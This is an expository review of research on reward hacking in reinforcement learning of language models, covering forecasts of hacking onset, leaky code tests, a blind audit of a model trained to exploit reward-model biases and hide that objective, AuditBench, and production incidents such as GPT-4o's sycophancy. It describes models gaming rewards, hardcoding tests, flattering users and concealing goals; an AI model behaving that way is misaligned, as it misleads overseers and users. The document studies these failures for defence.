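Lyu and colleagues could forecast which exploit would take hold first because they had planted the exploits and knew how often the policy produced each one. A developer planning a large run also wants to know at which step hacking will take over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva try to forecast that step in *SimHack*, using cheaper runs with a smaller model.

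Their policies write solutions to programming problems, and the reward comes from running the code. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points. It earns 3 more if it passes either the real tests or a weaker check that the policy can exploit, so a hack earns as much as a correct solution. In the main environment, the policy can influence the tests that grade it. In a second one, it can fit its code to the few examples shown in the prompt.

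Here the onset is the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack, or the last step if the run never reaches half. Repeated runs with the same settings have different onsets, so Deng and colleagues forecast a distribution of onsets for each recipe. A recipe consists of the starting model, the order of the training prompts (the curriculum), and settings such as the learning rate and the number of responses sampled per prompt.

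### How the simulator updates a prompt

For each training prompt, the simulator stores three probabilities: that a response is correct, that it hacks, and that it does something else, such as giving a wrong answer or failing to compile. The starting values come from responses sampled before any reinforcement learning. At each simulated step, the program draws responses for the prompts that the recipe schedules and then updates every prompt by

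new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β,

rescaled so that they sum to one. The multipliers α strengthen or weaken what the policy already does on a prompt, and the shifts β add something new. Both depend on the responses drawn for the whole batch, so a rewarded hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on another.

The table follows one prompt through two steps with 16 responses each. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

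| | Correct | Hacking | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| Step 1: responses drawn | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Multiplier α | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Shift β | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Probability after step 1 | 24% | 5% | 71% |
| Step 2: responses drawn | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Multiplier α | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| Shift β | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Probability after step 2 | 26% | 14% | 60% |

In step 1, the raw value for hacking is 1.0 × 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. The three raw values sum to 0.992, so rescaling hardly changes them. None of the responses to this prompt were hacks, so the increase comes entirely from rewarded hacks on other prompts. In step 2, the policy hacks once on this prompt and receives the reward, so the multiplier rises as well.

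The actual program applies the update to log-odds, the logarithms of the probabilities of "correct" and "hacking" relative to "other", which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. It weights each response as GRPO does, by its reward minus the prompt's average, divided by the standard deviation. Each prompt gets a short list of numbers for how strongly it affects others and another for how strongly others affect it, because a separate influence for every pair of the 992 prompts would need nearly a million numbers. Deng and colleagues choose these numbers to make the behaviour recorded in the small runs as likely as possible, then hold them fixed while simulating 100 runs of each new recipe.

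### The test on eight recipes

They collected 325 training runs covering 33 recipes, with more than 19.3 million responses, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe, and forecast the onset of hacking for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. As a comparison, they used five of the ten real runs of each of these eight recipes to predict the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

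| Forecast from | Error in median onset | Loss for early onsets | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five real runs | 23.5% | 8.3% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 7.9% | 0.85 |

A simulation can beat five real runs of the same recipe because five runs give a noisy estimate. The other five runs, which serve as the answer, are noisy too. If medians behaved like averages, the medians of the two halves would lie equally far on either side of the centre of all ten runs. A forecaster who knew that centre exactly would then make half the error of the five real runs, or about 12%. SimHack's average error is therefore about as low as this test can measure, so the test can't show how much better than five runs SimHack really is.

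The recipe with a lower learning rate also makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Its error was exactly zero for both SimHack and the real runs, which is what the scoring rule gives if no run reaches the halfway point. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. SimHack was closer on six of the other seven recipes.

The column for early onsets matters more to a cautious developer. It scores forecasts of the 20th percentile, the step by which one run in five has reached its onset, and penalizes forecasts that are too late four times as heavily as those that are too early. SimHack had almost no advantage here, doing better than the real runs on four recipes and worse on three.

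The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 GPU-hours each. But the starting probabilities for the main environment came from 1,024 responses to each prompt, or about a million responses from the larger model. That is roughly 17 times as many as an average run in the dataset produced. Sampling takes less compute than training on the same responses, and the same samples can be reused for every recipe that shares a starting model, but the paper doesn't report how much compute the sampling took. It would hardly matter to someone comparing dozens of recipes, but someone considering only one could use less compute by starting the run and watching it.

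### Why the initial hacking rate misleads

Even without a simulator, one would expect a policy that already hacks often to reach the onset of hacking sooner. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a Prime Intellect post by Jessica Li, supports this idea. Li asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word, using a different word in each run.

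| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Hacks that were more frequent initially always started earlier, and above 1% each doubling of the initial frequency made hacking start about three steps earlier. The lowest rates are imprecise, though. All six percentages match multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" may have appeared only once, twice and three times in the initial sample. Li concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe, but the experiment provides little evidence about hacks that a policy might never produce during a run. Even at 0.16%, a batch of 128 stories would contain "Tuesday" about once every five steps.

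Other experiments in the same post show that the initial rate isn't enough to predict when hacking starts. Prime Intellect kept the model, the writing prompts and the rewarded word ("silver") the same, and changed only how the stated part of the task earned reward. In one version, a response had to pass every check to earn anything, which the model almost never managed. Half the responses contained the word by step 38. When the task was so easy that the model got full marks from the start, this took 47 to 51 steps. It took 58 and 77 steps in two versions where the score could improve gradually. Training seems to favour the hidden word most when there is nothing else to learn from the stated task. The post reports only one run per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

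Deng and colleagues found cases where a policy with a higher initial hacking rate took much longer to reach its onset than one with a lower rate. The initial rate also could not have ranked their eight test recipes, because all eight started from the same model and so had the same initial rate.

An average hacking rate can also hide whether responses to the same prompt differ, and GRPO can reinforce hacking only where they do. Suppose one policy always hacks on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, while another hacks in 2% of its responses to every prompt. The first policy's average rate is five times higher, but its responses to any given prompt either all hack or all don't, so GRPO can't favour hacking over other behaviour. With the second policy, GRPO can reinforce hacking on every prompt. SimHack also uses the initial rates, but separately for each prompt and together with the rate of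 correct answers.

Rare hacks can also matter more than common ones. In the second environment, most responses that passed only the visible examples were ordinary failed attempts. Code written deliberately to return the example answers was much rarer, but it eventually dominated training.

### Responses per prompt and the order of the prompts

Sampling more responses per prompt can make hacking start earlier, because training has more chances to find and reinforce a rare hack. This creates a tradeoff for developers, who often sample more responses to find correct solutions to hard problems.

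The order of the prompts is easier to change. Deng and colleagues simulated a random order, three simple rules (prompts with the most hacking first, the same prompts last, or the easiest prompts first) and several orders they had designed by hand to delay hacking. They then trained real policies with the four hand-designed orders that did best in simulation, the random order and the three rule-based orders.

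Across the eight, the simulated and real median onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. Hacking began 96.6% later on average with the four chosen designs than with the four ordinary orders. Before onset, their share of honest solutions was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. Starting with easy prompts, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. The suggested reason is that hard prompts then pile up late in training, when few correct solutions remain to compete with the hacks.

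The 96.6% is hard to credit to the simulator alone. The ordinary orders include one that puts the most hackable prompts first, which nobody trying to avoid hacking would choose. We also can't tell how much of the delay came from choosing well among the designs and how much from the ideas behind them, because there are no real runs of the designs that the simulator ranked lower. The correlation of 0.79 is better evidence that the simulated ranking is useful.

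### What the forecast takes for granted

SimHack predicts when a known kind of hacking will take over, but it can't discover a new kind. Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes before training and had a program that labelled every response. If this program failed to detect an unforeseen exploit, it would label the responses "correct" or "other", and the simulator would treat the exploit's spread as ordinary learning or ordinary failure.

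They also fitted the simulator to small runs with the same prompts and loophole as the large ones. Because each prompt has its own fitted numbers, the simulator cannot make predictions for a prompt that the small runs never used. Both models belong to the Qwen3 family and could already exploit the loopholes. In the traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, only the larger networks found the harmful strategy. In a case like that, the small runs would contain no hacking to fit the simulator to.

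The reward in these experiments comes from executing code, so a response either passes or fails. A reward model gives graded scores, and the gradual drift it causes, such as longer answers, may have no clear onset. One could define onset by a threshold and train the simulator on that, but nobody has shown that such forecasts transfer from small policies to large ones.

### Whether exploitable tests harm training

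Delaying hacking is only worth the effort if exploitable rewards make the policy worse. Tests that accept wrong code are common. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and compared each patch that passed the tests with the developers' own fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed but behaved differently on 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Sonnet 5.5 found one on 57.8% when given an excerpt of the correct fix, and on 32.0% without it. The share of exploitable tasks therefore depends heavily on the attacker, so it is misleading to report it in an audit as a fixed property. Tests had also accepted wrong code in actual training data. A language model judged 6.9% of 873 solutions from one open coding agent's training set to be wrong fixes.

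Rajan makes no claim about what such tests do to a trained policy, but cites an experiment that examines this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 short Python exercises. One version's reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other's came from a separate set of about a hundred per exercise, which wrong code is much less likely to pass. The setups were otherwise identical, with five runs of 400 steps for each version. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the rule that a gap of less than 1.5 percentage points would count as harmless.

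On exercises outside the training set, the policy trained on the weak tests ended 0.20 points behind, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap. Its training reward was 8.37 points higher, so the weak tests made progress look better without measurably changing what the model could do. However, the range treated as harmless is wide, because training improved the policies by only about 1.6 to 2.9 points in total, and a real loss of 0.75 points would be a large part of that gain.

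Zhang also ran an audit before training. It sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and recorded what share of those that passed the weak tests failed the strict ones. Across exercises, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the strict tests during training. On the exercises that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the strict tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Two other model families gave similar results. The audit successfully predicted where training would reward wrong code, but it didn't predict harm. Checking every rewarded program that failed the strict tests in the main model confirmed only 48% as wrong, partly because the strict tests are themselves faulty.

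Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) report a very different result in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on arithmetic with a checker that was correct except for one planted error. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models began answers with that word but mostly kept doing the arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off below normal. When the accepted word was "python", the models learned to write a program and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

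The word itself is harmless, so the difference must come from the behaviour that goes with it. Egashira and colleagues measure this by how much, on average, answers containing a phrase beat other answers to the same question, as judged by a correct checker. Among the many three-word phrases they tried, those that were common at the start led to collapse if they went with worse answers and to a plateau if they went with better ones. Rare phrases faded away if they went with worse answers but could spread if they went with better ones. This link to answer quality is the same property that the odds ratio measured for planted biases, and here too it had to be combined with frequency.

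The checker's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one pair of experiments, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, either on both sides of it or on only one. The one-sided checker accepted half the range of wrong answers but led to worse results, apparently because training pushed the model toward answers that were consistently too high or too low.

These findings are compatible with Zhang's. A program that wrongly passes the tests for one exercise is usually useless on the next, and it earns no more reward than a correct program. For the most common error in Zhang's runs, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training had not settled on a single trick. By contrast, a rewarded word earns reward on every question, including those the model can't solve. The exploits in SimHack also spread across prompts. After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and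 Joshi also conclude that whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a theory of random checker errors. It treats types of answer somewhat like competing species, with those that earn more reward becoming more common. The outcome depends on J, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is above zero, as in Zhang's tests, correct answers become dominant and random errors only slow the process down. But if the policy can influence the errors, J changes during training, so the initial error rate alone can be misleading. A checker that wrongly accepts any answer containing a certain phrase may start with J close to 1 and end with J near zero, once every wrong answer contains the phrase.

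### Whether longer training raises the hacking rate

In Zhang's main experiment, the share of rewarded programs that failed the strict tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Since 400 steps might have been too few to show a rise, Zhang registered a second experiment and trained two other models for 800 steps, with three runs for each set of tests. The share of groups whose only rewarded programs failed the strict tests didn't grow in either model. For one model, the experiment could have detected a rise of about 3.5 points over the run. For the other, the evidence is weak because the experiment would have missed a rise of four points about 63% of the time.

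When an exploit works on many prompts, its final rate depends largely on when the run stops. The word "Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories when the run ended at step 100, and it was still spreading. That figure alone would suggest a moderate problem, while the figure at step 50 might have suggested almost none. In such cases, forecasting the onset is more useful than forecasting the final rate, because the rate tends toward saturation if training continues long enough.

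Chance limits any forecast made before the run. Gupta and Joshi report that when policies learned maths from a judge that gave only yes-or-no verdicts, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The runs differed only in their random seed, so nothing in the recipe could have predicted which five would collapse. Signals measured during the run might help. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) study one that appears before visible hacking, when the policy learns to assess whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the flawed reward will accept it. This signal can only be measured once the large run is under way, so it could help a developer decide when to stop but not which recipe to start with.

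## A blind audit of a policy trained to exploit reward-model biases

Beigi, Jin and Huang measured their early signal inside the policy, not in the reward model. This suggests another use for a pilot run. One could train a policy briefly, then examine it to find out which features it has learned to exploit. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can find what a trained policy has learned to exploit. One group at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models, and four other teams investigated it without knowing this. Three of the four found the hidden objective.

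### How the model was made

The original model was a version of Claude Haiku. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its data. Both models were trained in three stages.

First, the model read synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models, attributed to a fictional Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, Python variables in the wrong naming style, and sports answers that ask about the user's favourite teams, and they penalize health answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They also supposedly give extremely low scores to any response admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour, which gives a model that optimizes for high scores an incentive to hide the other 51 biases.

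The second stage trained the model to act on what it had read. Marks and colleagues fine-tuned the Haiku model on responses written under a special system prompt and then used reinforcement learning. The replication used DPO, which is simpler to run. For each prompt, the Llama model wrote six responses, four of them under instructions to maximize its reward-model score. A language model given the list of biases then counted how many of the relevant ones each response applied. DPO trained the Llama model to prefer the two responses with the highest counts to the two with the lowest. The reward thus came directly from the list rather than from a reward model trained on comparisons.

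The third stage taught the model to conceal its objective. In the replication, Claude came up with ways to get the model to confess and wrote conversations that used them, sometimes including the start of the model's reply. DPO then trained the model to prefer responses that revealed nothing over responses that confessed.

An example from the replication shows the effect. When asked to explain photosynthesis, the model gave an efficiency of 3.5%, added that this was roughly 1:28 odds, and ended by recommending documentaries. When the user asked about these habits, the version from before the third stage attributed them to biases in reward models, while the later version said it found the odds format helpful.

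### Biases the model had only read about

Both groups held back five biases from the second stage. The replication also removed every training example in which the model had applied, or could have applied, one of the five. Both the Haiku and Llama models still exploited biases that training had never reinforced.

Sheshadri and Gupta's group tested the Llama model on 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five used in training and five held out. They wanted prompts where the bias would look plainly wrong, such as a request for a French onion soup recipe, or for home remedies after two days of vomiting blood. DPO made the model exploit both kinds of bias more often, and the concealment training didn't reverse this. Because the prompts gave the model such obvious opportunities to exploit the biases, the rates don't indicate how often it would do so in ordinary conversations.

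The results depended on the training method. Ordinary fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses increased the trained biases but made the held-back ones rarer than they had been after training on the documents alone. The replication suggests that this probably happened because the filter missed some examples in which the model could have applied a held-back bias but hadn't. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate those examples, so it learns not to apply the bias. DPO trains the model only on the difference between two responses, so a pair in which neither applies the held-back bias teaches it nothing about that bias.

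The covariance rule would not have predicted the spread to held-back biases, because it only describes how a feature changes on prompts where the policy receives rewards. Here, behaviour learned on some prompts carried over to others. If ordinary policies generalized in the same way, an audit could correctly list everything the reward model scores highly on the training prompts and still miss behaviour that appears elsewhere. But these models could extend the pattern because they had been trained on text about the biases reward models supposedly have. An ordinary policy may have been trained on papers about real biases, such as length and flattery, but it is an open question whether that would be enough for it to generalize in the same way.

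It is also debatable whether the models learned a general objective or a collection of related habits. One test gave the model several news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. The article attributed the preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. The model then answered a question about an unrelated article. A model that generally aims to please reward models should follow the preference more often when it is theirs. Over training, the difference in how often the model followed the two kinds of preference grew by 11 percentage points for the Haiku model but only slightly for the Llama model, whose confidence intervals largely overlapped. The replication describes the Llama model as having internalized an objective, but this test gives that description little support.

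### What the four teams could see

The three teams that found the objective had access to the model's weights and training data. Their methods included searching the training data, questioning the model and reading its activations with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it didn't find the objective. One team's failure is weak evidence about the value of access, since the teams also differed in their members and methods.

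Searching the training data was more useful in this audit than it usually would be, because the data included documents that described the biases and explained that reward models gave them higher scores. Someone who noticed an odd habit, such as putting chocolate in a soup recipe, could search for it and find the explanation. The data from an ordinary pilot run would contain prompts, responses and rewards, but no document explaining what the policy had learned.

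Questioning worked partly because the concealment training applied to the assistant's replies. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of the conversation as well, the simulated user revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples. They also gave the model a text describing an assistant with strange habits and had it complete a sentence about the cause of those habits. This worked in 11.4% of samples, so a few dozen attempts would probably succeed at least once. Both techniques rely on the model having read a description of its own biases. A policy that learned to write long answers from rewards alone may have nothing comparable to reveal.

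The SAEs in the original audit had a similar advantage, because their training data included the synthetic documents. An SAE trained on thousands of pages about reward-model biases is more likely to have latents for that subject. Developers can also train an SAE on their own data, but in a normal run that data wouldn't concentrate on the fault the auditor is looking for.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated the game in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. They gave the same challenge to a language-model agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, and it found the hidden goal only 42% of the time.

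All four human teams examined the same flawed model, so the game also couldn't measure false alarms. A team intent on finding a flaw might have reported one in a normal model too. A later game at Anthropic addressed this by giving a human auditor and an automated agent five models, three trained to sabotage work and two benign, and asking them to tell which were which.

### Concealment and one latent in the replication

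The replicated model was harder to question. Before the concealment training, it often confessed to the automated interrogator. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the interrogator already knew the biases or could write the start of the model's reply. The two sampling techniques that had worked on the Haiku model also essentially failed.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used 100 samples for each technique, which is enough to show a real difference only for sentence completion. If that technique still worked 11.4% of the time, 100 failures in a row would be almost impossible. But if the simulated-user technique still worked 1.2% of the time, it would fail on all 100 samples about 30% of the time, so the two models may differ very little on that technique.

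They then examined the model's activations with an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, which had never been trained on the synthetic documents. They summed each latent's activation at the token that names the assistant as the speaker, across all the DPO prompts, and inspected the 20 latents with the highest totals. One of these was active where the model applied a bias. It responded to country populations in brackets, unnecessary decimals, film recommendations and encouragement to vote. It was also active on the documents about the biases.

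A single latent shared by such different habits would fit a common mechanism, but the evidence for one is still weak. Sheshadri and Gupta's group report where the latent is active, but not whether deleting it removes the habits, and SAE studies of reward models have shown that a latent's activity can easily fail to predict the effect of deleting it. In the original Llama model, the latent responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and less distinctively to machine learning, so its usual label would have given a reader little reason to suspect reward hacking. The researchers knew the biases before they read the 20 latents. They didn't run a blind audit, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped one.

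### Testing the tools on other hidden behaviours

A fair comparison of tools requires more than one model and more than four teams. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 other hidden behaviours. Three of these behaviours resemble familiar reward hacks: flattering the user, deferring to the user's errors, and hardcoding test cases. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. Every model was also trained to conceal its behaviour, using one of two methods.

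Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It submitted ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any of them was correct. This rule is generous, so the differences between tools are more useful than the success rates themselves. The table gives some results, averaged over all the models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success (%) |
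|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with helper | Has the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0 |
| User sampling, with helper | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with helper | Writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6 |
| Petri | Supplies summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the model's activations toward honest answers | 22.3 |

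The helper is another language model that writes a varied set of inputs for the tool. Without the helper, the investigator did no better with those three tools than with chat alone, partly because it seldom used them well. Given text completion alone, it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs.

SAEs gave little benefit overall. They helped most with a model that opposed AI regulation, raising the number of successful investigations from 1 to 8 out of 16, although prefilling with the helper succeeded in 15. For the model that hardcoded test cases, the SAE pointed to latents for the input and output formats of programming problems. These were relevant, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and never tested for hardcoding. A person might have followed up on the latents, so this result depends as much on the investigator as on the SAE.

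How a model was trained also made a large difference. Averaged over the tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training. The model in the original blind audit had also learned about its biases from documents, so it may have been an easier target than a model that had learned only from demonstrations.

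### Reading a pilot policy

None of the model groups tested in AuditBench matches an ordinary pilot policy. A pilot policy learns from rewarded examples of its own behaviour, which resembles the demonstration training that made models harder for investigators to audit. But it is easier to audit in another respect, because developers don't normally train it to conceal anything, whereas every AuditBench model was trained to do so. Sheshadri and Ewart's group also caution that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces in a model than a tendency that develops more diffusely.

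A developer can find an exploit without the pilot policy admitting to it. Flattery was visible in ordinary replies, and the investigators in *AuditBench* reliably found it by chatting. Deference was harder to find. Chat alone revealed it in 17 of 64 investigations, compared with 41 when the investigator also had summaries of longer test conversations. Finding some exploits may therefore require prompts over several turns, even when the policy isn't hiding them.

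Single-turn prompts must also cover enough subjects. Many of the 52 biases could appear only in a particular setting, such as a recipe, a poem or an answer in Spanish. If one prompt in 200 asks for a recipe, a random sample of 100 responses has a 61% chance of containing none, and a reader could not notice the chocolate. Sampling separately by topic, as the automated search for reward-model biases does, avoids this. The developer can then compare the pilot's responses with the starting policy's, and use the reward model to score counterfactual pairs for any feature that has become more common.

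These methods can find only what the policy has already learned. Marks and colleagues gave the model written descriptions of the biases and then trained it to exploit them, so the teams were looking for a tendency that was certainly there. In a short pilot against a real reward model, the policy has to discover the biases by sampling, and the pilot may end before it finds those that take longer, such as the self-praise bias in the CHERRL experiments.

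## Production cases: what audits found late or missed

In the blind audit, the people who trained the model knew which biases the teams were looking for. When a company trains a chatbot on its own rewards, nobody has a list of biases to look for, and the first sign of one may be a user's complaint. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for a playful style apparently spread the word "goblin" through several generations of ChatGPT models.

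### A reward for playfulness

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

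The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, a system prompt asking for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The prompt's request for playful language explains part of this. But the word had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to follow such personalities.

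OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to audit responses sampled during reinforcement learning. They compared the rewards for responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out immediately. It tended to favour responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

This comparison shows which way training pushed the words, but not that the words themselves raised the reward. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and this reward was meant to favour playfulness. Counterfactual pairs, with each goblin swapped for a plainer metaphor, would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report any. It also doesn't report the size of the advantage. Even a small advantage could matter, since a mild bonus in the earlier example raised a word's use from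 2% to 75% of responses.

### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without it. OpenAI tracked both words over training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, using invented numbers, the share of responses mentioning a goblin might have risen from 2% to 6% with the prompt and from 0.1% to 0.3% without it. Training would have roughly this effect if it raised the log-odds of the word by the same amount whatever the system prompt. The covariance rule can't predict this spillover, just as it couldn't predict the spread to held-back biases in the blind audit's model.

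The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers often reuse a model's responses as fine-tuning examples for its successor. If some of those responses contain "goblin", the next round of reinforcement learning starts from a policy that already uses the word more often. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation showed that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were similar tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

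GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's query. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

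The audit established that the reward favoured the words, that their use grew with and without the Nerdy prompt, and that they were in the fine-tuning data. OpenAI cautiously infers that the reward caused the wider spread. The contribution of the fine-tuning data is also an inference. Training one model without the Nerdy reward and another on filtered data would test the two explanations separately, but the published account describes no such runs. Because OpenAI changed both the reward and the data, a decline in the words' use in later models wouldn't show which change was responsible.

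### Whether an earlier check could have found it

The comparison that exposed the reward required responses from reinforcement learning and a word that someone already suspected. Anyone who suspected "goblin" before training could easily have tested it by adding goblin metaphors to a few hundred playful answers and scoring both versions. But nobody had a reason to test that word ahead of thousands of others.

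Automated search doesn't need a list of suspected features, but it might have discarded the goblin metaphor because its judge didn't class it as a flaw. OpenAI grants that a single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming. The metaphor becomes annoying through repetition, which a judge that evaluates one pair of responses at a time can't detect. The word may also have been too rare to appear in the search. If one response in 500 contained it before training (the real figure isn't public), a search of 300 responses would have a 55% chance of missing it.

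A pilot run looks more promising. A developer could train a small policy against the Nerdy reward, compare the frequency of every word in its responses before and after training, and list the words that became more common, without having to suspect goblins beforehand. Someone would still have to decide whether more goblins under a playful prompt were a fault, which is easier if the comparison also covers responses without that prompt. The developer could also monitor word frequencies during the full training run, since it produces the responses needed.

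### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy was a much more familiar fault. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

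The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the later post, OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Neither post gives the weights of the rewards or their scores for agreeing and disagreeing answers, or describes retraining the model without the new reward.

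The explanation does make sense arithmetically. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of a main reward m and a user-feedback reward u, with weight w on the feedback. For agreement f, the covariance that sets the initial direction is

Cov(f, r) = (1 − w) Cov(f, m) + w Cov(f, u).

As an invented example, if the two covariances were −0.02 and +0.05, a feedback weight of 20% would give a total of −0.006, and sycophancy would at first decline. At 30%, the total would be +0.001, and sycophancy would grow. Testing each reward separately would give the same results at both weights, so an auditor has to test the combined reward at the weights that training will use. OpenAI says that each of the changes had looked beneficial individually.

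Before the release, offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, including those for behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talk to each model before release thought it felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't explicitly part of their testing, and no evaluation in the release process tracked it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive numbers, launched the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

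The A/B test was weak evidence that the new reward was sound. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The new reward was also based on thumbs ratings, so if people give a thumbs-up to flattery, the same bias raises both the reward in training and the test results.

By then, researchers had ways to test a reward for sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman had published one the year before, and Fein and colleagues later measured how often open reward models favor responses that agree with a user's wrong suggestion. Such a test of the combined reward might have caught a preference for agreeing with false claims. It would probably have been less useful for detecting encouragement of anger or impulsive decisions, where there is often no correct answer to compare with.

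OpenAI's remedies mostly concern the trained model. The company promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, to let testers' judgments block a launch even when the metrics look good, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early. In the first post, it also said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which would change the reward itself. But OpenAI did not commit in either post to testing a reward for sycophancy before training on it.

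### Faults in Avalon-M1's training environments

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the developers, a company called General Reasoning, did audit the scoring beforehand. They trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work in groups of up to nine agents, all using the same weights. It learned in 147 environments, each of which supplies tasks and a way of scoring the work, such as a set of hidden tests. These environments are not reward models learned from comparisons, although a language model, GLM 5.2, graded the tasks that used rubrics. The case is still relevant to reward models because people inspected a score before optimization and the policy then found faults they had missed.

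After the pre-launch audits, Zarov and colleagues merged another 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories during the run. These figures overstate how many exploits the audits missed, because many of the fixes dealt with crashes, impossible tasks or agents interfering with each other's files, and many of the publicly released environments joined only during the run, as their developers published them. The paper doesn't report how many faults the pre-launch audits caught, so we can't calculate what share they missed.

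For each kind of exploit or flawed reward, the table gives the number of environment repositories with at least one fix. Some repositories count in several rows.

| Fault | Example | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Answer revealed to the policy | Feedback lists the hidden tests by name | 60 |
| Constant answers earn credit | A program that always reports an error | 16 |
| Work passed to existing software | A "Rust" server that starts a Python server | 15 |
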